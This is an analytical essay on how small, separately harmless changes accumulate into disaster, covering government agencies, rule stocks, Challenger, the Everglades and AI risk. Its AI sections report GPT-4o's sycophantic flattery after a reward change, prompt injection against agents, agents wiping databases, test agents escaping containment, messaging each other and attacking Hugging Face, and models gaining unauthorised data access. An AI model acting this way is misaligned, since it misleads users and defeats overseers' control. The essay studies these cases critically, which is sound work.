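An agency could avoid closure by correcting its own faults, which would be a better outcome. In *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016) studied whether adapting helps agencies survive. They followed 142 independent American agencies from 1933 to 2011, 74 of which closed, and counted an agency as having adapted when its official statement of purpose changed.

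Changing the statement of purpose made no clear difference by itself to whether an agency closed, but the timing of the change relative to a new law affecting the agency did. An agency that changed its statement in the year before such a law was over seven times as likely to close as one that did not, and one that changed it two years before was about four times as likely. An agency that waited until two years after the law was 88 per cent less likely to close.

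Boin and colleagues conclude that an agency is safer waiting for orders than adapting in advance. They suggest that an unprompted change attracts attention and makes politicians think the agency has problems. If so, political selection favours obedient agencies, and an agency that sees a slow harm coming takes a risk by acting on it.

But the evidence for cause and effect is weak. A change counts as "proactive" only if a law followed within a year or two, which excludes agencies that adapted and were then left alone. An agency already under attack might rewrite its purpose to try to survive, and Congress might then pass a law it was already preparing. In that case, the threat would have caused both the change and the closure. Proactive changes were also rare, occurring in about 1 per cent of the years observed, and a new statement of purpose may not have changed how anyone worked.

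### The growing stock of rules

The work of a closed agency usually continues, so the stock of rules shows accumulation better than the list of agencies does. In *Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap*, Adam, Hurka, Knill and Steinebach (2019) measure accumulation by counting the pairings in force between targets (what governments regulate) and instruments (how they regulate it). A limit on sulphur dioxide from power stations counts as one policy, and a tax on the same emissions counts as another. With 50 possible targets and 10 instruments there are 500 possible pairings, so a country that uses 100 of them has a portfolio of 20 per cent.

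By this measure, environmental and social policy grew over several decades in developed democracies with very different governments. Additions far outnumbered removals. Part of the reason may be that people tend to overlook removal, as they do in experiments, but new rules also respond to real demands, and some people benefit from existing ones.

The measure counts good and bad rules alike, so a ban on lead in petrol adds to a country's stock just as a requirement to fill in a pointless form does. It also misses changes in strictness, since a limit made ten times tighter still counts as one pairing. Growth in the stock shows that governments seldom remove rules, but it shows that harm accumulates only if many of those rules do harm, alone or together.

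Rules can do harm together simply because the same staff must enforce them all. In *Triage Bureaucracy*, Knill, Steinebach and Zink study what public bodies do when they have more to enforce than they can manage. They use "triage", a term from emergency medicine, for the decision to attend to some tasks and delay or neglect others. The environmental and social agencies they compare across European countries differed greatly in how much they neglected, even though the number of rules had grown for all of them.

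They attribute the differences to three things. Politicians are more careful about adding work if voters will blame them when it is not done. Some agencies can more easily get extra money and staff. In some agencies, employees are committed enough to absorb the overload by working harder or more cleverly. Neglect therefore does not increase at a fixed rate as the stock grows.

Arithmetic suggests that overload should bring a gradual decline in enforcement rather than a collapse. If an inspectorate has 1,000 hours and each rule needs 10, it can fully enforce 100 rules. With 110 rules it has to leave 9 per cent of the work undone, with 150 a third, and with 200 half. Neglect begins with the 101st rule, but each further rule adds only a little to it. With 50 per cent more inspectors, the inspectorate could fully enforce 150 rules.

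A small further step has a large effect only if something else happens as well. Overworked inspectors might resign and leave even more work to those who stay, or the one inspection they skip might be of an unsafe dam. Knill and colleagues describe differences of degree, which fit a gradual decline better than a threshold but do not rule out a threshold that those agencies have not reached. Neglect may also be hard to see, because an office under pressure has good reason to drop tasks that nobody will miss immediately, such as routine monitoring, and keep those with deadlines or people who would complain.

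More rules can also make things better. Limberg, Steinebach, Bayerlein and Knill (2021), in *The More the Better?*, compared the growth of environmental rules with environmental results in a group of developed countries. They found that additional rules improved results, provided that the administration had the capacity to carry them out. An overloaded government can therefore hire more staff instead of cutting rules. Cutting rules may lose benefits that a larger staff would have secured.

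### Expiry dates and offsets

Governments have tried to build removal into the rules. A sunset clause ends an agency or law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so inaction, which usually keeps existing agencies and laws in place, ends them instead.

Boin and colleagues' two studies of American federal agencies produced different but compatible results on sunset clauses. In their study of independent agencies, they found that those with a sunset clause were about two and a half times as likely to close in a given year. In their earlier study of New Deal agencies, they found no significant effect, but only 11 of the 63 agencies had such a clause. They still estimated that a clause raised the risk of closure by about two-thirds, with a margin of error from a reduction of about 30 per cent to a fourfold increase, which easily includes the later result. Lewis also found that agencies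 designed to be temporary were more likely to close.

Closing an agency that was meant to be temporary is a modest achievement, and it is little evidence of how well sunset clauses work on agencies that would otherwise be permanent. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and most American states copied it within a few years. Reviews took a lot of time and ended few important agencies, and a number of states later repealed or suspended their laws. Texas kept its system, which reviews most agencies about every twelve years. It has abolished several dozen, but the legislature far more often renews an agency and amends its powers. Those amendments may be more useful than the closures, since they can remove a bad practice without closing the agency.

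Review clauses, which some AI laws also contain, are weaker. They require someone to reexamine a rule, but the rule stays in force if nobody acts on the findings.

Offset schemes target the total amount of regulation rather than individual rules. Under the one-in-one-out policy that Britain introduced in 2011, a ministry imposing a new cost on business had to remove an existing cost of at least the same size. The government doubled the requirement in 2013. British Columbia had earlier aimed to cut its count of regulatory requirements by a third in three years, and it exceeded that target by 2004. Governments can therefore reduce the total, or at least the part they count, when they commit to a numerical target.

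It then matters which costs count toward the number. The British scheme left out taxes and rules that came from the European Union, and in 2016 the National Audit Office criticised a later version for excluding some of the largest new costs, including the National Living Wage. A more serious problem is that measuring cost to business encourages governments to remove rules because they are expensive, whether or not they are harmful. Governments may be tempted to trade away a costly safety rule that saves lives, while a cheap rule that does steady damage can stay.

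Offsetting a new rule by removing an old one also helps less if the danger comes from how rules interact. The total stays constant, but the new rule forms untested combinations with the rules that remain. With 100 rules in force, each replacement removes 99 old pairs and creates 99 new ones.

### How fast whole societies disappear

Robin Hanson's argument about cultural drift depends on the claim that neighbouring cultures used to replace failing ones quickly. The best-known attempt to measure this is Soltis, Boyd and Richerson's *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), which used ethnographers' reports from New Guinea, where many small societies fought one another until recently. Depending on the region, between 1.6 and 31.3 per cent of groups disappeared in each generation. A group could disappear without most of its members dying, since the survivors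 of a defeat often scattered and joined relatives elsewhere.

These rates are high by the standards of modern states, but they would still improve customs only slowly. Soltis and colleagues estimated that one beneficial trait would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose 10 per cent of groups have a useful custom, only groups without it die out, and offshoots of the surviving groups fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. If 10 per cent of the groups without the custom disappear each generation, the custom takes about 42 generations, or just over 1,000 years, to reach 90 per cent of groups. At the highest New Guinea rate it would take about 300 years, and at the lowest nearly 7,000. Real selection would be slower, because groups also die out through bad luck, disease or having larger neighbours.

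The New Guinea evidence weakens Hanson's account of the past more than his worry about the present. If group extinction took centuries to spread a single custom even among warring societies, it could not have corrected a new harmful norm within a few generations, so modern societies have lost less protection than he supposes. But New Guinea is only one region, and rates elsewhere may have differed.

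Groups can also improve without any of them dying out. *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (Boyd and Richerson, 2002) models people who sometimes copy the customs of more successful neighbouring groups. A beneficial custom that has become common in one group can then spread to the next, much faster than it would if groups without it had to die out and be replaced. If a fifth of the groups still without the custom adopted it every ten years, it would spread from 10 to 90 per cent of groups in about a century.

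Copying on this scale requires neighbours who live differently, whose success is visible, and whose success really comes from the custom in question. Visible success made the difference in the sorting experiment, but outside the laboratory it can mislead. A village that sees its neighbour harvest more yams may copy the neighbour's planting ritual along with the planting method. If a custom's harm appears only after two generations, everyone may copy it while the neighbour still looks successful, and copying, the faster route, then spreads the harm.

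## Accidents traced to many small changes

Counts of closures and repeals show how long institutions last, but not how small changes combine to do harm. Accident investigators can trace this because they have the memos, test results and minutes an organisation produced before a disaster. But they study only cases that ended badly, so they cannot tell how often the same behaviour leads to disaster.

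### The O-rings of Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them, the second as a backup for the first. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. When tests and flights showed damage, both raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

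| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–79 | Under pressure, the joint opened slightly instead of closing | Thiokol doubted that this mattered, and NASA kept the design although some of its own engineers called it unacceptable |
| November 1981 | On the second flight, gas eroded a ring by 53 thousandths of an inch | NASA left the damage out of the top-level review for the next flight |
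| December 1982 to March 1983 | The backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened | NASA reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February to March 1984 | Two rings eroded on one flight | NASA accepted further erosion, because Thiokol predicted at most 90 thousandths and a ring had sealed in a test with 95 missing |
| January to February 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, there was soot behind the first ring | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable, and flights continued |
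| June to July 1985 | A first ring had eroded by 171 thousandths and never sealed, and its backup had eroded too | NASA's booster manager placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

The 1984 decision left a margin of about 5 per cent, and the erosion found in 1985 was nearly twice the predicted maximum. Managers concluded that this ring had never been able to seal and that a weak leak check had missed the problem. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that the damage was in a nozzle joint. If the prediction had failed there, she said, the similar prediction for the joints between segments was suspect too.

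The leak check could damage another safeguard, the putty that shielded the rubber rings. After assembly, technicians forced air into the joint to test the seal. The air could blow holes in the putty, and during launch those holes directed jets of hot gas at the rings. Inspectors found damage in the joints between segments on one of the first nine flights, when NASA mostly tested at 50 to 100 pounds per square inch. They found it on six of the next 15, according to the Commission's table, when NASA tested at 200 pounds. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 per cent as NASA raised the pressure in two steps. A Thiokol engineer and NASA's booster manager testified that they knew about this effect. They accepted more damage in exchange for better evidence that the first ring would seal.

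Cold weather made the problem worse because cold rubber springs back slowly. In Thiokol's 1985 tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. When Challenger launched, the joint was at 31°F.

The night before the launch, managers looked at the temperatures of only the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. The Commission included the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights included the four coldest would be about 1 in 300. The higher leak-check pressure does not explain the pattern. In the 15 flights after NASA raised that pressure to 200 pounds, all four cold flights had damage, but only two of the 11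 warmer ones did.

Challenger does not meet the second condition of the accumulation claim, that each change is too small for people to notice or resist. A NASA engineer, Leon Ray, called for a redesign in 1977. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his managers that an O-ring failure could kill the crew, and in October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" The Commission found that those who made the launch decision did not know the recent history of the O-rings, or that Thiokol had first advised in writing against launching below 53°F. The small steps still mattered, because each flight was only slightly harder to justify than the one before.

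### How the warnings came to look normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" to describe how NASA judged each new sign of damage against what it had already accepted. The Helsingborg planners did much the same when they measured a border strip from the newest house. According to the Psych Safety summary of her 1996 book, Vaughan found that NASA's managers broke no rules and were conforming to their organisation's norms, contrary to the usual story that they knowingly gambled with lives.

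In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warning signs did not look alarming when they appeared. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by one with less or none, and engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances, such as the cold at the January 1985 launch, were so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Others became routine, and repeated damage seemed to show that the machine was behaving as predicted.

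Vaughan also blames two features of the organisation. The first was what she calls a culture of production, in which schedules and budgets mattered as much as engineering. NASA stopped flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not stop for an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. The second was structural secrecy, in which the people responsible for oversight relied on the project engineers for information. Each level of review passed the same conclusion upwards, which made it look better tested than it was.

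Vaughan overstates how widely the O-ring problem was understood when she says that everyone at NASA knew about it and its history and misjudged the risk. The Commission lists senior officials who had never heard of Thiokol's concern about cold, and the chief of the astronaut office called the joint "the secret seal". The sociologist Charles Perrow also objected that Vaughan's emphasis on culture understated the power managers had over engineers. The argument on the evening before the launch supports him, because Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice not to launch while their engineers still opposed launching.

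NASA changed its procedures after the 1986 Challenger disaster but lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, when a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights, and engineers had come to accept it. Vaughan, who worked on the Columbia investigation, reports that the centres' safety offices were still funded by the activities they oversaw, and that political and budget decisions had undone some of the improvements. Even a highly visible disaster had therefore not permanently ended the harmful practice of accepting known problems.

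### Rasmussen's migration towards the boundary

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered a more general reason why small departures tend to go in the same direction. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he argued that people have some freedom in how they do a task, and they try small variations. Management pushes them towards cheaper methods, and they find for themselves which methods take less effort. Their choices have three boundaries, past which the organisation goes bankrupt, the workload becomes intolerable or an accident happens. As people move away from the first two, they tend to move towards the third.

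This movement is selection rather than drift, because it favors work practices that cost less and take less effort, much as the market in Ithaca selected for ticket sales.

Backup safeguards can hide these changes. When a system has several, the failure of one may have no visible effect, so people see little reason to repair it. Suppose four independent safeguards each fail once in 100 uses. The chance that all four fail together is 1 in 100 million. If three have stopped working unnoticed, that chance rises to 1 in 100, although the daily work looks the same.

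Rasmussen's main example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. His diagram of the accident starts with separate decisions that made the ship less stable, such as adding equipment, overloading trucks and carrying too many passengers. The company had also moved the ship to a port whose berth required a different docking procedure, and managers rushed the crews, who had developed unsafe habits. People in different departments made these decisions to save money or time, and none of them could see all the decisions together.

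He thought that a larger safety margin would help less than expected because people would adapt and use it up, and that safety campaigns work only while they continue. He preferred to show workers where the dangerous boundary lies and let them practise near it. At NASA this would have meant stating a temperature limit based on tests. That remedy depends on someone knowing where the boundary is, which is often the main point people dispute before an accident.

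### The Everglades

The Florida Everglades changed much more slowly. Farming there adds a clearer interaction to the ones Odum described. According to *The Everglades wetlands*, people began draining the land for crops and settlement in the late nineteenth century. Their canals, levees and pumps changed when, where and how much water flowed downstream. The Historical Society of Palm Beach County's *Geography* reports that fertiliser and animal waste from farms and ranches carried phosphorus into rivers and swamps. There, cattail, which thrives on phosphorus, replaced the native sawgrass and affected animal habitats.

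The undisturbed marsh received very little phosphorus, most of it from rain. Drainage made large-scale farming possible, and the canals then carried the farms' phosphorus into the marsh. The canals alone would have altered the flow of water but brought in much less phosphorus. There would also have been fewer farms without the canals, and their waste would not have travelled as far. Together, the canals and farms therefore probably did more harm than the sum of what each would have done alone, though measuring the difference would require estimating their separate effects.

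The threshold in this case is a concentration of phosphorus in the water. Florida later set a long-term limit of 10 parts per billion, because the marsh's natural plants and animals start to change above roughly that level. If a marsh began at 6 parts per billion and each farm added half a part, the first eight farms would keep it within the limit and the ninth would exceed it, although the ninth added no more than the others. The marsh changed gradually after it passed that level, as cattail spread over years. Phosphorus stored in the soil can keep feeding the cattail after the inflow falls.

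The Everglades are a poorer example of unplanned change than Odum's account suggests. In 1948, after severe floods, Congress approved a large federal flood-control project for the region, which a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers history (2012) covers in two chapters. The damage was also partly foreseen. In a 1929 book about the destruction of the Everglades, the botanist John K. Small warned that it was "not too late to act". Engineers planned much of the drainage, but nobody chose the combined result of drainage and farming.

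### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A third case took days instead of decades. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a language model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

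OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that teams preparing such updates often tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them into one model and tested that model before release. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of each user, and more recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that steer a model's behaviour during training.

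The sequence, as OpenAI gives it, was as follows:

- **Before release:** The combined model did well on offline tests, which use prepared questions. It also did well in A/B tests, in which a small group of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared the results. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it decided to launch because users had responded well.
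- **Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April:** OpenAI rolled the update out to all users.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, staff concluded that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the problem.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- **Friday 2 May:** The company published its detailed account.

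OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, which "had looked beneficial individually", may together have weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, while each of three new signals scores the flattering answer 0.4 points higher. With one or two of the new signals, the honest answer still scores higher overall, by 0.6 or 0.2 points. With all three, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, a reversal that testing each new signal separately would not have revealed.

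OpenAI did not show that the changes interacted. The ratings alone may have caused most of the problem, since people tend to reward agreement. To find out, a company could train a model with each combination of the changes (eight models for three changes) and measure how sycophantic each one is. The case is good evidence that testing changes separately is not enough, but weaker evidence that these changes interacted.

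In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that OpenAI had made its training more complicated faster than it had improved its tests. He estimates that it had hundreds of measurements to check before release, and thinks so many good scores made it easy to discount what nobody had measured. He disagrees with some respected people in his field who suspected that the flattery was deliberate and that OpenAI withdrew it only because users objected. One of his reasons is that staff who train model behaviour at several companies told him they weren't thinking about keeping users engaged.

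The testers' doubts were similar to the NASA engineers' objections, but vaguer and much less serious. The outcome differed because OpenAI could see the update's effects within days and still had the old version, which is relevant to the case for staged release. OpenAI acknowledged risks of emotional over-reliance and harm to mental health but did not estimate how many people the update had harmed.

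### Normal accidents and AI agents

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) explains accidents without assuming a gradual decline in standards. He argued that some technologies combine two dangerous properties. Their parts interact in ways nobody expects, and they are tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complicated but has plenty of slack. A nuclear power station has both properties, so small faults that would be harmless separately will sometimes combine into an accident, even if everyone does their job well. Perrow called such accidents normal because the system's design makes them unavoidable in the long run.

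If pressure has worn down the safeguards, as Rasmussen argued, better control of that pressure should help. But if the danger lies in the design, as Perrow argued, more safeguards may only add more interactions, as May's stability condition suggests. Perrow concluded that society should redesign some technologies and abandon others.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger thinks companies are repeating NASA's mistake with AI agents, language models that can act for a user, such as by running programs. In Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, he points out that agents' output is unreliable, especially when an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads. Yet companies let agents take important actions and relax their checks when nothing goes wrong. Under pressure to cut costs and be first, companies come to treat "temporary" shortcuts as normal. Rehberger also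 lists failures that happened without an attacker, including agents that formatted hard drives or wiped a working database.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December post, Willison (2025) welcomes Rehberger's argument and asks whether anyone will care before an attack causes serious economic harm. Past success is even weaker evidence of safety here than it was for O-rings, because attackers, unlike hot gas, can change their methods. But NASA had a design standard of no erosion and recorded each departure from it. Rehberger's closest equivalent is that companies warn users to check an AI's answers while selling agents that act on their own. He describes a plausible process but doesn't measure how many companies have reduced human checks, or by how much.

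In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to be confined to a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) classes this as a normal accident in Perrow's sense. It argues that such accidents can be useful, as the Morris worm was in 1988, when a student's runaway program led to the creation of a computer emergency team. In *Fragments*, the software writer Martin Fowler (2026) instead blames AI companies for having too few controls. The two views conflict because a normal accident would have happened even under good management.

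The public record shows that more than one safeguard failed. The agents got out of the test environment, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 joined the attack. According to the dates in OpenAI's technical report, the attack ended on 13 July, but the company did not find out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. Several safeguards failing at once does not prove that standards had been slipping for months. Showing that would require evidence of earlier, smaller escapes that people at OpenAI had noticed and accepted.

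A related discovery at Anthropic, another AI company, fits Rasmussen's account better than Vaughan's. According to Fowler, the publicity led Anthropic to check its own models, and it found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' data. If nobody had noticed these cases before the check, staff could not have come to see them as normal. The safeguards had failed without visible effect, as Rasmussen would expect.

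### Hindsight and the organisations that escaped

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 by giving people accounts of little-known historical events. Those who were told an outcome judged it more likely than those who were not told did. An investigator who knows that an O-ring failed will pick the O-ring memos out of thousands about other parts.

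In the Challenger flight data, the strength of the link between cold and joint damage depends on which joints are counted. The Commission's comparison matches the damage in the joints between segments, one of which failed on Challenger. If damage in the nozzle joints is also counted, the Commission's table shows damage on ten of the 20 warmer flights, and the probability that all four cold flights would show damage by chance rises from about 1 in 300 to about 1 in 11. Before the accident, nobody knew which joint would fail. The cold was still a good reason to delay the launch, especially given the laboratory tests, but the flight record was less clear than it now looks.

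Broken rules are also weak evidence of what caused an accident. Rasmussen observes that people almost never follow instructions to the letter, which is why workers can strike by "working to rule". Suppose investigators find a broken rule on every day with an accident, but would also find one on 90 per cent of accident-free days. Finding a broken rule then makes it only about 1.1 times as likely that the day had an accident.

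A fair comparison must include organisations that made similar departures and came to no harm. The Air Force's Titan programme comes close. Thiokol based its design on the Titan rocket, and gas routinely broke through the putty in Titan test motors too. In 1984 a contractor reminded NASA that more than a thousand Titan joints had flown without a failure. The same warning sign therefore preceded a disaster in only one of the two programmes. The Titan joint fitted more tightly and bent less, so the physical design probably mattered more than any difference in how managers treated warnings.

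The Titan record also did not rule out a serious risk. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. A shuttle launch used six joints between segments, so even if they were as safe as Titan's, the risk could have been about 1.8 per cent per launch, or one loss in 56. The shuttle's 24 successful flights were compatible with a risk of up to about 12 per cent per launch. Repeated success was some evidence of safety, but not enough to justify accepting an unexplained fault that could kill the crew.

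Most of the faults that NASA tolerated never destroyed a shuttle. Vaughan notes that many parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission. The programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Fowler similarly objects that a writer on finance identified a warning sign of the last crash without counting how often the same sign had appeared with no crash after it. The same objection applies to his question, in the same article, about when AI will have its "Challenger-moment".

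Research on high-reliability organisations examines the opposite cases, in which organisations do dangerous work with few serious accidents. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company that ran a nuclear plant. They found that these organisations trained people heavily, used overlapping checks and were willing to let the people closest to a problem decide. On a carrier, even a junior member of the deck crew can stop a landing. In one well-known example, a sailor reported losing a tool on the deck. Officers sent the aircraft already in the air to land elsewhere until someone found the tool, and the next day they commended the sailor. Such organisations remove small hazards quickly because people are credited, not punished, for reporting them.

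However, these researchers chose organisations with good records, which may have come from luck rather than good habits. Accident investigators face the same problem in reverse. *The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, examined the American nuclear weapons forces, which had never had an accidental nuclear explosion and looked highly reliable. It found a series of near-accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder that was probably a bear, and a faulty alarm at another base sent pilots running to nuclear-armed aircraft.

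A better study would record departures when an organisation first accepts them, then follow every one, whether or not it leads to an accident. NASA has collected confidential reports of unsafe events in American aviation since 1976, and most of those events ended without an accident. Because reporting is voluntary, even these reports cannot show what share of small departures ends in disaster.

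## Arguments that AI adds up to a systemic harm

Writers on artificial intelligence have to argue that small changes happening now could lead to a disaster, whereas accident investigators start with a disaster and trace the small changes that led to it. Two papers make the case about AI in detail. One argues that people may hand over so much work and so many decisions to AI that they lose control of their own societies. The other argues that many limited harms from AI could leave society too weak to survive a shock.

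### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to work, think, pay taxes and fight. This need has given some protection even to people without a vote. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over economy, culture and state as AI takes over the work and decisions that made people necessary. It could happen without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or an AI that seeks power.

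In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. If AI made the economy ten times larger while labour's share fell from 60 to 10 per cent, workers would earn two-thirds more in total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people lose influence even as they prosper. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford necessities.

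A falling labour share does not by itself take power away from humanity, because the owners of AI companies are also people. Kulveit and colleagues answer that these owners would face pressure to delegate to AI too, since it would make decisions faster than they could follow. They also cite an argument that owners can lose power when technology changes quickly, as the English landed aristocracy did to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so the example does not show that people as a whole can lose it.

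Culture used to have a safeguard, because a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. An idea that AI systems can produce and pass among themselves would not need living followers to survive. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reader's rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, calls this a great point. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. They acknowledge that the actual harm was small.

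Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them a reason to educate people and share power with them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might resemble a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can ignore its citizens. Norway is an exception, since it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Established institutions can therefore survive when a government depends less on taxpayers, although Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff it.

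Kulveit and colleagues argue that damage can spread among the three systems, even though they might be expected to keep one another in check. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on influencing laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did with theirs. Remedies can also shift the problem from one system to another. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the danger as people losing their jobs and then being unable to afford to live, which a guaranteed income would largely solve. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that such an income would leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer depended on them.

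### Selection in the wrong direction

Robin Hanson worries that selection between cultures has become too weak to remove harmful norms. In the gradual disempowerment scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues, selection is strong but favours the harmful change. They expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose business to firms that do not, and states to face similar pressure.

If firms that have handed most decisions to AI produce 10 per cent of an industry's output, and their output grows 5 per cent a year relative to their rivals', they would reach 90 per cent in about 90 years. At 20 per cent a year, they would reach it in about 24. Fiercer competition therefore brings the harm sooner in this account, although it would help in Hanson's.

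The remedy is therefore to change what competition rewards. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and restricting what AI systems may own. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs firms, the more they gain by evading it.

Competition does not always favour removing people. In 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a self-driving car company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. Regulators and customers could see that harm and knew who had caused it. But when many firms each contribute slightly to a general loss of human influence, customers have little reason to change supplier.

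Users may even prefer conversations that could harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that users might come away with false beliefs, or judge and act in ways that did not reflect their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for these effects. A company that trained its models on such ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse, as OpenAI may have done with its sycophantic update. The same paper suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win on speed but express human values less faithfully, important work will reflect those values less, even with people still taking part.

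### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a decline from which humanity could not recover. Most writers on existential risk from AI have imagined a sudden event caused by one extremely capable system. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes a second route, accumulative AI risk, in which smaller harms wear down society's resilience until some event triggers a collapse.

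She sets her scenario in 2040 and calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of its harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, personalised propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power grids, and private laboratories use AI to design pathogens. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth.

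Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and protests and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Failures spread to hospitals and communications, governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh calls the cyberattack the tipping point. By the time it comes, earlier harms have already pushed society past the threshold of fragility at which it can no longer absorb such an attack. She does not say where that threshold lies or what would warn people that they were near it.

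The outcome depends on how quickly society repairs itself. Suppose society can absorb a shock of size 100 and faces an attack of size 40. If AI harms reduce that capacity by 5 a year and repairs restore 2, capacity falls to 40 after 20 years. If repairs restore 4, the fall takes 60 years, and if they restore 5, capacity stays at 100. Kasirzadeh expects repair to weaken as harms accumulate, which would make capacity fall sooner, but she gives no rates.

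Her choice of trigger also weakens the example. The hypothesis is that a modest shock could bring down a fragile society, but a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids would be a disaster for any society. To isolate the effect of accumulation, we would have to compare it with the same attack on a society that had not suffered the earlier harms. Those harms would plausibly make the damage worse, since a blackout is harder to manage when nobody believes official announcements, but we can't tell from the scenario by how much.

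Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, a local outbreak that disrupted economies around the world. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but most of the disruption passed, so it gives little reason to think the damage would be permanent.

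### How the arguments meet the four conditions

| Condition | Gradual disempowerment | Accumulative AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes keep arising | Competition rewards each further handover to AI | AI causes many kinds of social harm |
| Each is too small to notice or resist | Each handover looks useful, and those who refuse lose out | Each harm looks local and manageable |
| The changes interact | Lost influence in one system weakens it in the others | Harms amplify one another until a shock sets off cascading failure |
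| Nothing removes them fast enough | Selection favours them | Damage outpaces repair |

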